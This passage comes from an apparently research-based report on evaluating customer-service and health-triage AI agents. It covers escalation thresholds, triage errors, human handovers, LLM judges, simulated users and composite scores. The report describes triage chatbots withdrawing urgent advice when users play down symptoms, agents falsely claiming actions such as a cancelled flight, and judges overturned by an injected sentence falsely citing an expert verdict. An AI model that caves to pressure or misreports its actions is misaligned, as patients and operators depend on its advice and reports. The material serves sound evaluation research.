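Suppose a needless handover costs the airline $5 in staff time and a missed one costs $45 in complaints and corrections. The threshold is 5 / (5 + 45) = 0.10, so an agent that is 85% sure it can manage alone should still escalate. If the two errors cost the same, the threshold is 0.50. With costs of $5 and $45, agent A's errors in the table cost $1,000 and agent B's cost $2,200. Never escalating would cost $3,600, and always escalating $4,600.

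A low threshold produces many unnecessary handovers. When a conversation has just over a 10% probability of needing a person, about nine in ten such handovers will turn out to be unnecessary. The agent is still right to make them, so low precision is not in itself a fault.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives an equivalent rule. Every handover costs c_l in staff time, and every wrong action by the agent costs c_w, the full cost of an error. The agent should then escalate when its probability of error exceeds c_l / c_w. If an error costs the airline $50 in all, which is $45 more than the $5 for a handover, the threshold is again 10%.

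They then tested how eight models behave. Each model made a yes/no prediction, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, with a hint stating how accurate a simple rule was in such cases. It then chose whether to act on the prediction or escalate. The researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time, which was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. By the formula, GPT-5-mini acted as if an error were about twice as bad as a handover, and GPT-5-nano as if it were about 11 times as bad. An operator that switches models could therefore change its escalation rate drastically without changing its instructions.

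Stating the penalties for errors and handovers helped some models. When an error was penalized four times as heavily as a handover, GPT-5-mini chose the option with the lower expected penalty in 64.7% of cases by default, in 75.8% when the prompt stated the ratio, and in 87.1% when it also had more room to reason. Qwen3.5-9B barely improved until it had both the ratio and room to reason. The models were fairly small and made isolated predictions, so these figures may not apply to long service conversations.

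A customer-service agent also gets no hint about its accuracy, so it has to estimate p itself. The eight models were right 75–80% of the time on average, but their behaviour without a hint implied an estimated accuracy of 76–97%. It is safer for an operator to estimate p from past conversations. Staff can label a sample, work out how often each type of request needed a human, and set the agent to escalate the types whose rate is above the threshold.

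When the policy explicitly names a case, the agent doesn't need to estimate anything. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a deployed customer-service agent that can answer, ask a clarifying question or hand over to a human. A language model normally chooses among these, but ordinary code enforces the handover rules and limits how many clarifying questions the agent may ask. An airline could use the same approach to block any promise of a refund on a booking more than 24 hours old until a human approves it.

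### Missed and needless emergency referrals

Deciding when to escalate is more dangerous for health chatbots. They usually can't transfer a user to a person, so they escalate by advising the user to seek urgent care. Doctors call advice that is not urgent enough under-triage and advice that is too urgent over-triage.

In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) gave each chatbot 112 invented psychiatric cases at four levels of urgency, each in a single message with all the relevant facts. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), every time by recommending an assessment within 24–48 hours instead of immediately. Of their 786 errors, 763 (97%) overstated the urgency, and they rated more than half the routine cases as too urgent.

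The chatbots that missed fewer emergencies also tended to over-triage more (a rank correlation of −0.73). They ranked the cases in a similar order of urgency but used different thresholds between the levels. When the researchers adjusted the thresholds for each chatbot, accuracy improved and the chatbots caught just as many emergencies. A chatbot that makes many needless referrals may need a different threshold more than better medical knowledge. But that threshold can't be based on the chatbot's stated confidence, because the chatbots reported high confidence in 96% of their answers, including all 23 missed emergencies.

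*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reported a much higher rate of missed emergencies. The study tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex. The tool under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (51.6%). It over-triaged non-urgent cases in 83 of 128 responses (64.8%), mostly by advising a routine doctor's appointment, and never sent a non-urgent patient to an emergency department.

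The 51.6% comes from only four cases, which describe two conditions with and without test results. One was a worsening asthma attack, which accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, and the other was a dangerous complication of diabetes. In a separate check with four textbook emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reaction, the tool missed none. The study is good evidence that the tool can miss emergencies that develop gradually, but not that it misses half of all emergencies.

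The way the test asked for an answer may also have affected the result. The tool had to choose one of four letters and could not ask questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same four emergencies to six other models:

| Format | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|
| Original prompt, answer as a letter | 17% |
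| Message in a patient's words, free-text answer | 50% |
| Message in a patient's words, answer as a letter | 21% |

In every free-text answer that counted as under-triage, the model had told the patient to get care the same day. The scale has no level between "emergency department now" and "within 24–48 hours", so the graders chose the less urgent level for these answers. Free text sometimes gives better results. In an earlier test with the researchers' own asthma case, three models chose emergency care in 0–24% of runs when they had to answer with a letter and in 100% when they could write freely. An evaluator should therefore decide in advance how to score "see someone today" or "go to hospital if it gets worse", and report how much the results depend on that choice.

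According to eWeek's *Would ChatGPT Health Recognize Your Medical Emergency?*, OpenAI objected that people use the tool in ongoing conversations, where they can add details. This criticism of the method is fair, but a longer conversation also gives the chatbot more chances to make mistakes.

*Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found under-triage rates of 2–17.2% and over-triage rates of 8–29%. The studies it covered defined these errors differently, and the lowest under-triage rate may reflect a definition that counted only potentially harmful cases.

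### Escalating too early, too late or not for long enough

An agent can hand a conversation over too early, even when the conversation needs a person. If it transfers a customer before finding out what is wrong, the person who takes over has to ask the basic questions. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models on health conversations one turn at a time and scored what each reply told the patient to do next. If a patient writes only "I feel dizzy", the right reply is a question with a brief safety warning. When the models were instructed to be brief, safe and action-oriented, they asked for more information in only 33.5% of the cases where they should have. They often recommended care before they had enough information.

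A grader for conversations that might require escalation needs more than two categories. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026) uses 453 HealthBench conversations that doctors had sorted by whether they called for an emergency referral. The doctors judged that 139 did and 134 did not, and that for the other 180 it depended on facts the user had not yet given.

An agent can also escalate correctly and then back down. *SIM-UT* (2026) tested medical triage chatbots with simulated patients who played down their symptoms. The chatbots initially recognised emergencies such as suspected meningitis in a child, so a test that stopped after the first reply would have scored them as correct. But when the user made light of the symptoms without adding any new medical information, they withdrew the advice in the next turn and ended the conversation. A version for Kenya initially kept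 its advice in only two of nine scenarios. After the developers revised the system, the versions based on ChatGPT and MedGemma kept it in all nine.

To measure lateness, an evaluator can mark the first turn at which the agent had enough information to show that a human was needed, then count the turns until the handover. For the bereaved customer, that turn came when the agent looked up the booking and found that it had been bought three days earlier. Mazza and Levi's policy would allow the customer to ask three times before the agent had to act. That rule is easy to check, but every customer who reaches a human under it has already been disappointed at least twice.

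### What happened after handovers at Alibaba

The best evidence on the effects of late handovers comes from a field experiment on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 647 customer-service workers and 680,676 chats in August 2024. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 of the workers to supervise an AI agent, which handled some of their standard requests. The other 345 handled every chat themselves.

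For requests simple enough for the agent, chats in the supervised group were 16.8% shorter. Customers in that group were about as likely to contact the company again about the same problem within seven days, but their ratings were 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale.

A human could enter a chat in three ways. The monitoring software called for one when a request exceeded the agent's abilities (a technical escalation) or when it detected frustration or doubt in the customer (an emotional escalation). Supervisors could also step in on their own initiative. For each type, Wang and colleagues compared the chats with similar ones that a worker had handled from the start:

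| Type of intervention | Share of chats | Duration | Repeat contact | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation | 44.1% | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Emotional escalation | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6 points | −0.93 |
| Supervisor stepped in | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2 points | −0.52 |
| No human took over | 35.0% | −64.6% | No clear change | −0.86 |

Repeat contact is in percentage points, and the fall of 3.2 points is only weakly significant (p < 0.1).

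Humans could repair a technical failure, but the chat took longer. They did much worse when the software handed them the chat because the customer was upset. These handoffs tended to come late, after frustration had built up, while technical escalations and supervisors' own interventions came much earlier. Wang and colleagues conclude that intervening early keeps a conversation recoverable.

The workers' behaviour fits this explanation. After an emotional escalation, they replied more slowly, sent fewer messages, asked for less information and offered fewer solutions than after other types of escalation. An LLM-based evaluation rated their messages about as empathetic as those in the other chats, so an empathy score alone would not have shown the drop in effort.

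But Alibaba randomised the workers, not the type or timing of the intervention. The researchers matched chats on 12 characteristics of the customer, the worker and the request, but they could not match on whether the customer would also have become angry with a human worker. Customers who are already angry at the agent are probably harder to please than the average customer with the same request, so some of the 0.93-point drop may not be due to late handovers. A stronger test would randomly vary the frustration detector's sensitivity.

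The bottom row of the table is another reason to distrust the containment rate. These chats were all "contained" and were far quicker than chats with human workers, but customers rated them 0.86 points lower. Repeat contact did not rise, so the agent may have solved the problems about as often as a worker would have. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to the agent's style of communication. An operator should therefore report repeat contact and ratings for contained conversations alongside the containment rate, though only 17% of all the chats in the experiment received a rating.

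The experiment also shows that needless handovers, besides taking up workers' time, draw their attention away from customers who need it. Workers who supervised the agent had more attention for the chats it could not handle. Those chats became 1.8% shorter, and their ratings rose by 0.09 points.

### What the human must be told

A well-timed handover can still fail if the person taking over has to start again. *Agentic Metacognition* (Xu, 2025) lists what the agent should pass on: the full conversation, the original request, any partial results, the state of the task, and the reason for the handover. The customer should also be told about the transfer and the reason for it. The list is sensible, but the paper's experiment hardly tests it, because the monitored agent made only three handovers, one of which ended in success. That is too few to explain why this agent succeeded in 83.6% of 517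 runs, compared with 75.8% for an unmonitored one.

For the bereaved customer, a useful note to the colleague might read as follows:

- **Request:** cancel the flight on 14 May and refund it, because of a death in the family.
- **Booking:** bought three days ago, $420 for the ticket and $35 for a checked bag.
- **Done so far:** looked up the booking, changed nothing. The booking is still active.
- **Reason for handover:** a refund more than 24 hours after booking needs human approval.
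- **Told the customer:** the bag fee is not refundable, and an approved refund takes seven days.

The last item matters because the colleague has to keep or correct any promise the agent made. The full conversation contains the same information, but a colleague handling several chats at once may not have time to read it.

A grader can check the handover note in the same way as a reply to the customer. Errors in the note can do more damage than those in a reply, because the colleague may act on them. If the note repeated the agent's false claim that the flight was already cancelled, the colleague might approve the refund and leave the booking active. An evaluator can check whether the note was complete by counting how often the colleague asks the customer for something the agent already knew. A grieving customer who has to explain the death a second time has had a poor handover, even if the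 agent escalated at the right moment.

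## How far judges, human raters and simulated users can be trusted

A grader has to decide whether a handover was warranted, or whether a reply was accurate or kind. The grader can be an LLM judge, a trained human rater, the users themselves, or software that checks the log and the records. In most tests a language model also plays the user, and its mistakes affect the agent's score.

### Four ways to grade a conversation

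| Grader | What it can see | Cost | How it errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | The log and the records | Work to write each check, then almost nothing | Misses whatever its author did not think of |
| LLM judge | Any text it receives | Usually cents or less per verdict | Varies in strictness and reacts to wording |
| Trained human rater | Any text, plus knowledge of the business | Minutes per conversation | Disagrees with other raters when criteria are vague |
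| User | The messages, and later the consequences | Almost nothing, but few users respond | Can't see the records, and may rate the outcome instead of the agent |

Software checks give the same result on the same log every time, but they can be shallow. Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, tested 17 models on 500 scenarios based on real support calls. Their software checked that the agent called every required tool, recovered from any call to an unavailable one, and ended the conversation. Ministral-8B, a small open model, passed these checks 86.8% of the time. LLM judges, which also considered whether the agent followed the procedure and invented any actions, passed it only 10.8% of the time on average.

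LLM judges are cheap. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026), 1,000 verdicts cost between $0.31 and $7.28 across five current models. Those verdicts were on short pairs of answers, and judging full logs would cost more. In one recent project, human raters took about 20 minutes per customer-service conversation, or more than 300 hours for 1,000 conversations.

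Trained people don't always agree. For *The Challenges of Evaluating LLM Applications* (2024), Abeysinghe and Circi had an expert and a novice rate a chatbot's answers to 40 questions about education reports. Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.52 for clarity, 0.31 for hallucination and only 0.12 for correctness. A rater has to know the reports to judge correctness, even though it sounds like the most objective of the three criteria. Because there was only one pair of raters, the figures may also reflect those two people more than the criteria.

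Users know best whether they got what they wanted, but they are poorly placed to check whether the agent acted correctly. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks and then rate the conversation. Of the conversations that failed the benchmark's check, participants rated 70.6% as successful; of those that passed, they rated 33% as unsuccessful or only partly successful. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the check misses much of what users care about, which is probably right, and some of the answer keys are also wrong. But participants had a customer's instructions and no answer key, so an agent that broke a rule in their favour could easily have looked successful to them.

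An operator can also raise an agent's user ratings without improving the agent. In *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) describe five agents at the digital bank Nubank, which asks customers right after a conversation how likely they are to recommend the service. They note that an agent's score goes up if it transfers hard cases and frustrated customers to staff. Nubank's card-delivery agent scored only 10 points below human experts, but staff take over when the agent's confidence is low, so the agent and the experts probably don't handle equally difficult cases.

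Ratings also depend on when the survey is sent. The bereaved customer who thanked the airline's agent would probably rate it much lower two weeks later, with no refund and the booking still active.

The best grader therefore depends on the dimension:

| Response-level dimension | Main grader | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Software for amounts and dates, an LLM judge for statements about rules | Tool results and the policy that applies |
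| Hallucination before the reply | Software for tool names and inputs | Human raters for false premises |
| Claims about actions | Software that compares each claim with the log and the end state | An LLM judge to extract the claims |
| Relevance, completeness and user effort | An LLM judge for unanswered questions, software for counting turns | Users' ratings as a cross-check |
| Tone and empathy | People choosing between pairs of replies | An LLM judge only after validation |
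| Escalation | Software for whether a handover happened, human raters for whether it was warranted | Written grounds for escalation |

### How to validate an LLM judge

Before replacing human raters with a judge, an operator has to measure how well the two agree on a sample of conversations that people have labelled by hand. For *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images, three experts independently labelled 100 conversations, 20 from each of five agents, without seeing the judge's verdicts. They had exactly the same instructions and data as the judge, so the comparison isolates how well the judge reasons but can't reveal missing evidence. For example, the judge and the experts can agree perfectly and all be wrong about a refund if none of them has the refund policy. At least one rater should therefore have access to everything on file.

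The raters also have to agree with one another. If they don't, the criterion needs rewriting before anyone tests a judge on it. Nubank requires a minimum level of human agreement before it trusts a judge, and Gupta and colleagues treat a kappa above 0.8 as a sign that the labels are well defined.

The next step is to compare the judge's verdicts with the human ones, corrected for chance. Suppose the raters fail 8 of 100 conversations and the judge fails 6, only two of which are the same:

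| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| Raters pass | 88 | 4 |
| Raters fail | 6 | 2 |

The raters and the judge agreed on 90% of the conversations. Because the raters passed 92% and the judge passed 94%, they would agree on 87% by chance (0.92 × 0.94 + 0.08 × 0.06), so kappa is 0.03 / 0.13, or about 0.23. The judge found only two of the eight conversations that the raters failed. A judge that passed everything would have had higher raw agreement, at 92%, but a kappa of zero. If the raters and the judge had each failed half the conversations, 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

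Kappa depends on how common failures are, so comparing it between datasets is risky. *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, reports a kappa of 0.77 for whole tasks and 0.69 for single criteria, and attributes the lower figure partly to agents having met two thirds of the criteria.

An evaluator should then look at each kind of error separately. In the example, the judge's recall for failures is 25% and its precision 33%. But eight failures are too few to measure recall, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 65%. To get more failures, the evaluator can add conversations that probably went wrong, such as those that led to a complaint, and then recalculate precision for the failure rate in ordinary traffic.

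Judges' agreement with people also varies by question. In *EVIDENT* (2026), which tests agents that operate graphical interfaces, three judges matched human labels on 88–92% of 126 runs. Most disagreements were about whether evidence supported the agent's claims, and few were about whether it had completed the task. The judge in *ToolTurns* also agreed with people more on task success than on dialogue quality. A judge with high overall agreement can therefore still be poor at assessing faithfulness.

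The evaluator should run the judge again on the same conversations. When Lukassen and colleagues sent the same general questions twice, the five current LLM judges repeated between 90.7% and 98.2% of their verdicts. A one-point difference between two agents could easily come from the judge's inconsistency alone.

Repeating a run can't expose errors that a judge makes every time, but a second judge model sometimes can. For *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of phone agents that adapt to their users, two judge models agreed on 95.9% of criteria. Laskar and colleagues found much less agreement among their five judges, with an average kappa of 0.52. GPT-5.4 passed 33.8% of conversations with the strictest judge and 58.6% with the most lenient. Yet all five judges ranked the same three models at the top, in the same order. An operator can therefore use one of these judges to compare two agents, but the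 pass rate means little by itself, and switching judges could change it even if the agent stayed the same.

### Counsel: checking what judges say about each step

A judge can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, which matters if developers use its comments to decide what to fix. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) introduces a public dataset to measure this. Two open models worked through τ-bench's retail tasks, and one of them also did data-science tasks. Two judge models, one run at two levels of reasoning effort, then examined each step. Each judge saw only the conversation up to that point, wrote a short critique and said whether the step contained an error.

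Three experienced data scientists, who could see the whole conversation, reviewed the flagged steps. They labelled each critique "spot on", right about the location but poorly reasoned, or "should not have flagged". The dataset has 1,131 labelled critiques from 225 trajectories. All three annotators labelled the same 15 trajectories, with an agreement alpha of 0.78, and then divided the rest among themselves.

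Pisupati and colleagues put the best judge's agreement with people at about 88% for the location of errors and 65% for the reasoning. Their counts for the customer-service conversations alone give these shares:

| Judge | Critiques | Spot on | Right step, poor reasoning | Should not have flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 375 | 58% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 425 | 34% | 24% | 42% |
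| Qwen3-235B | 204 | 63% | 26% | 11% |

More reasoning made the same model much more reliable. But even the two better judges gave a poor explanation for about three in ten of the errors they located correctly, so a developer should read the log before acting on a critique.

The table measures only precision, on which Qwen3 scores highest. Qwen3 located 182 real errors in these conversations, fewer than the 314 that GPT-OSS-120B located with high effort. Annotators didn't review the steps that no judge had flagged, so nobody knows how many errors all the judges missed. The annotators also read each critique before deciding whether it was right, and a persuasive one may have swayed them.

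### Length, position and confident wording

LLM judges have well-known biases, but the list has changed as models have improved. Lukassen and colleagues took pairs of answers of which one was known to be better, changed something that shouldn't matter, and counted how many verdicts changed. Because judges also change their minds at random, they subtracted the share that changed when they simply sent the original prompt again:

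excess = share changed by the alteration − share changed by repetition

The five judge models from 2026 show little position bias. Swapping the order of the answers produced an excess of at most 6 percentage points for these models, compared with 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o.

Lukassen and colleagues found that length bias reversed in newer judge models. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padded answers, but all five newer models judged good answers less favorably after the researchers padded them. Some of this may be sound judgment, since padding can make an answer worse. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), a guide to testing applications, still warns that judges prefer longer answers.

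Emotional wording and invented citations still affect current LLM judges. Emotional wording can also mislead typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text and cost far less than LLM judges. In tests, rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical typed decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. The answers were to maths and science questions, where a sad or angry tone is out of place, so the effect could be quite different for condolences in a service reply.

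A bias toward confident wording is the most worrying one when grading an agent that reports its own success. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* and *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) both list it as a known problem but don't report how large it is. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) measured a similar effect in *Grounded but Not Immune*. Their judges could query the database, run code and open files to check an agent's work. The researchers added one sentence to the prompt, falsely claiming that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict. This overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts.

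In 67–75% of the harmful reversals by two Claude models, the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the supposed expert. Remarks that used "definitely" had more effect than those that used "might", and stating that an error existed had far more effect than asking the judge to check for one. Even a remark by someone who admitted to only skimming the run reversed about one in ten correct verdicts.

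The effect was about half as large when the sentence appeared in the agent's log instead of the judge's instructions. The log version is closest to an agent writing "I've cancelled your flight", and it may help explain why Advani's judges so often missed false successes. The tasks involved databases, files, code and web searches, so the size of the effect in customer service is unknown. Still, an operator can easily keep earlier reviewers' verdicts out of the judge's prompt.

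### What makes a judge more reliable

Asking judges narrow questions seems to help most. For *iPrefBench*, people and the judge agreed on 95.7% of individual criteria, with a kappa of 0.89. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), the judge assessed each subgoal separately, using grading notes, and its kappa with a human rater was 0.84–0.92. That range is somewhat inflated because the researchers counted ambiguous cases as agreement. Laskar and colleagues asked for six ratings at once, but they also used different tasks, so the gap between their kappas and these only suggests that narrow questions help. But several narrow questions also worked better than one long prompt in Mazza and Levi's escalation test.

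Code can then combine the answers. Laskar and colleagues had a program, not the judges, decide whether each conversation passed. It required an acceptable outcome, no invented actions found by the judge, no serious faults found by the software checks, and scores of at least 4 out of 5 for procedure and safety rules. An operator can see which condition failed and change a threshold without running the judge again. However, a fixed threshold can turn a one-point difference between two judges into opposite verdicts, as when one gives a 3 and the other a 4.

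The judge also needs the tool log, as the false booking of flight AF123 showed. Brown and colleagues' results show that the log isn't enough if the prompt hints at an answer. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* recommends letting the judge answer "Unknown" when the evidence is insufficient, so that it doesn't have to make up a verdict. When a judge compares two replies, presenting them in both orders and averaging the probabilities removes position bias but doubles the number of judge calls.

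### When the simulated user makes the mistake

Even a perfect grader will give a misleading score if the simulated user behaves wrongly. Barres and colleagues checked for such errors in τ²-bench, where GPT-4.1 played the user. Two annotators compared every user message in each conversation with the simulated user's instructions. They called an error critical if it made the task impossible to complete, for example because the user asked for something that contradicted its goal.

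| Domain | Conversations | With any user error | With a critical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 47% | 13% |
| Retail | 50 | 40% | 12% |
| Telecom | 50 | 16% | 6% |

Barres and colleagues attribute the lower error rate in telecom to the simulated phone, which limits what the simulated user can do and shows it the real state of the device. The difference in critical errors, six conversations against three, could be due to chance, but the difference in total errors is too large for that.

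Critical errors limit the agent's maximum score. If they make 12% of retail conversations impossible to pass, even a perfect agent can pass only 88%. The maximum for pass^4, which requires passing all four attempts at a task, depends on how the errors are distributed across tasks. If they occur independently at random in each attempt, the maximum is about 60% (0.88⁴).

Newer models still make such errors. Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, kept GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 τ-bench tasks and changed only the model playing the user. An LLM judge checked each user against its own instructions, one criterion at a time. These are four of the seven models:

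| Simulated user | Agent's success | User followed all instructions | Cost per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.6% | 86.4% | $0.056 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.4% | 77.8% | $0.184 |
| Gemma 31B | 73.7% | 84.5% | $0.018 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.4% | 59.9% | $0.014 |

The same agent passed between 64% and 92% of the airline tasks, depending on which simulated user it talked to. Some of that spread is noise, because the agent attempted each of the 50 tasks only once, but the spread is far wider than the gaps between leading agents on the same benchmark. Two airline scores are therefore hard to compare unless both tests used the same simulated user.

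A successful conversation can still be a faulty test if the simulated user broke its instructions, as happened in 24.4% of the agent's successes. Most often, the user gave information before the agent asked for it, such as a name and phone number in the first message. These errors barely changed the success rate, but agents with such users made about one fewer tool call per successful conversation, so they passed without doing all the work the task was meant to test.

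The judge in this study may have missed some errors. Software found 54 telecom conversations in which the user never took an action that the solution required, and the judge had passed 23 of those users on every criterion. In some of these conversations, the agent may never have asked the user to take the action.

### Simulated users compared with real people

A simulated user that follows its instructions perfectly may still not behave like a customer. In Zhou and colleagues' study, 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o was polite about three times as often. People complained when something went wrong, while simulated users tended to suggest another approach. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. Most of the general-purpose models tested as simulated users made the agent look better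 than it did with people.

Simulated users rated the experience too favourably. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as much more human-like than people did and reported more willingness to use it again, though it was slightly stricter in judging whether the task was complete. Simulated users are also hard to make realistic. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote one model's instructions to reflect their findings, some of its behaviours became more like people's, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

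Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an agent's success rate with simulated users can be either lower or higher than its success rate with people. They chose 18 retail tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, based on how often a GPT-4o agent had succeeded with a simulated user in five attempts. People then tried the same tasks with the same agent. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded in simulation, it succeeded with 30.8% of American participants. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, its success rate with people was 39.0%.

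Part of the first gap comes from how the tasks were selected. An agent that fails a task five times in a row might still solve it on other attempts, so a fresh set of simulated attempts would probably also have produced some successes. Selection explains much less of the second gap.

Testing only with simulated users would have most disadvantaged speakers of African American Vernacular English, because it would have hidden the agent's lower success rate with them. By design, the simulated success rate averaged 50% across the 18 tasks. The agent averaged 50.6% with speakers of Standard American English but only 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English.

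Simulated users can also lead developers to fix the wrong problem. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people, and blamed the agent alone for 49% of the simulated failures but only 24% of those with people. Real participants more often misunderstood the task or left part of it out. They were paid to follow a script, and customers with a problem of their own might make fewer of these mistakes. But customers do make mistakes, and developers can't tell whether an agent catches them if its tests don't include any.

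Simulation can still be useful for comparing versions of an agent. Gupta and colleagues report a strong correlation between Nubank's offline test scores and its results with real customers. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulated users for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. Seshadri and colleagues' results are a good reason to recruit those people from more than one dialect group.

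## Combining response measures with action measures

An operator with reliable graders and realistic simulated users may have ten or more scores for each agent, and these will often rank the agents differently. One agent may complete more tasks, while another misleads fewer customers or takes less of their time. To choose between them, the operator has to decide whether a high score on one measure can make up for a low score on another.

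Evaluators handle this in three main ways:

- A weighted average multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. Any strength can make up for any weakness, at a rate that depends on the weights.
- A gate turns the whole score to zero if the agent fails a requirement, so nothing can make up for that failure.
- Separate reporting leaves the scores side by side, and the reader decides how to trade one against another.

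Suppose an agent scores 0.9 on three equally important dimensions and 0.1 on a fourth. The average is 0.70, which looks fairly good. A gate that requires at least 0.5 on every dimension gives 0. The geometric mean, here the fourth root of the four scores' product, is 0.52. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a geometric mean, partly because a hard gate lets one badly calibrated measure decide the result.

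### A weighted average that rewarded doing little

For *ToolTurns*, researchers gave nine models 2,620 problems, each with a vague opening request and two follow-ups. In one, a user asks when the "big game" is, and the agent has to find out that the user means a Los Angeles Lakers basketball game. An LLM judge rated each conversation from 0 to 1 on five qualities, which the researchers combined as follows:

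total = 0.30 × correctness + 0.20 × consistency + 0.20 × relevance + 0.20 × efficiency + 0.10 × adaptability

Consistency means that the agent's claims agree with the tool results. Efficiency means using no more tool calls and turns than needed, and adaptability means handling clarifications and corrections well. With these weights, an agent can offset a loss of 0.2 in correctness with a gain of 0.3 in efficiency. The judge separately decided whether the agent had fully met each request, and this measure of task success is not part of the total.

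GPT-5.4-mini had the highest total, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.8:

| Quality | Weight | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Opus 4.8 | Effect on GPT-5.4-mini's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.30 | 0.861 | 0.866 | −0.0015 |
| Consistency | 0.20 | 0.924 | 0.898 | +0.0052 |
| Relevance | 0.20 | 0.771 | 0.788 | −0.0034 |
| Efficiency | 0.20 | 0.696 | 0.604 | +0.0184 |
| Adaptability | 0.10 | 0.802 | 0.908 | −0.0106 |
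| Total | | 0.817 | 0.809 | +0.0081 |
| Task success | | 56.3% | 69.6% | |

GPT-5.4-mini leads because of its efficiency. If the weights for efficiency and adaptability were swapped, Opus would lead 0.839 to 0.827. The researchers don't treat such small gaps in the total as meaningful, but the 13-point gap in task success is hard to dismiss.

Across the nine models, the ranking by total score was only weakly related to the ranking by task success, with a rank correlation of 0.23, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. This is mainly because an agent can score well by doing little. Making few tool calls looks efficient, and an agent that claims little rarely contradicts its data. GPT-5.4-mini made only 3.6 tool calls per conversation, half as many as Opus. It handled 28.3% of opening requests without calling any tool, and succeeded on only 44.3% of those. GLM-5.2, by contrast,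 made 17.4 calls per conversation and came second on task success but seventh on the total.

With only nine models, a single model can dominate the correlation. Leaving out GPT-5.4-mini raises the correlation to about 0.64. The average was therefore a fair guide to most of these models but badly misleading for GPT-5.4-mini, which had an unusual mix of strengths.

One conversation shows how far the two measures can diverge. A user asked about Samsung's Galaxy S23, but the tool's list of phone brands stopped at Lenovo. GPT-5.4-mini reported that it couldn't confirm Samsung's entry and gave up on all three requests. It still scored 0.925, the highest total of any model on that problem, because it said nothing that the tools contradicted. Opus told the user that the database was unreliable and described the phone from its own knowledge. It passed all three requests but scored only 0.60 in total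 because its answers went beyond the tool results.

Each verdict can be defended. A phone's specifications are public, so Opus gave a useful answer. But an agent that filled a gap in an airline's refund rules the same way could invent a policy, as Cursor's support agent did.

The measure of task success is also flawed, because the judge was given only the tool results for the current request and sometimes treated a figure from an earlier request as invented. Its agreement with people was still higher on task success (kappa 0.68) than on the five qualities (weighted kappa 0.53, which counts larger disagreements more).

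An operator could include task success in the average. If task success made up half of the average, Opus would lead 0.75 to 0.69. But GPT-5.4-mini would still score 0.46 for the Galaxy S23 conversation, in which it did not help the user at all.

### A gate with six conditions

Cao and colleagues allow no such compensation. In their tests of three models on τ-bench, a conversation counts as a success only if it passes the benchmark's own check and meets six further conditions:

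U′ = U × C(compliance) × C(policy) × C(data) × C(actions) × C(intent) × C(questions)

U is 1 if the agent passed τ-bench's check and 0 otherwise. Each C is 1 if the agent met the corresponding condition throughout the conversation and 0 otherwise. The six conditions are policy compliance, policy faithfulness, data faithfulness, agreement between the agent's claims and its tool calls, respect for the user's stated preferences, and an answer to every direct question. GPT-5 judged them using the policy, the expected actions and the full log. Cao and colleagues left tone out of the formula because every agent had a perfect score on it.

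The table gives each result before and after the gate, including pass^4 (success in all four attempts at a task).

| | GPT-5 | Kimi-K2-Thinking | Mistral-Large-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail: success rate | 79% → 58% | 61% → 27% | 68% → 16% |
| Retail: successes that broke a condition | 27% | 56% | 76% |
| Retail: pass^4 | 58% → 24% | 31% → 4% | 46% → 3% |
| Airline: success rate | 60% → 44% | 48% → 30% | 40% → 9% |
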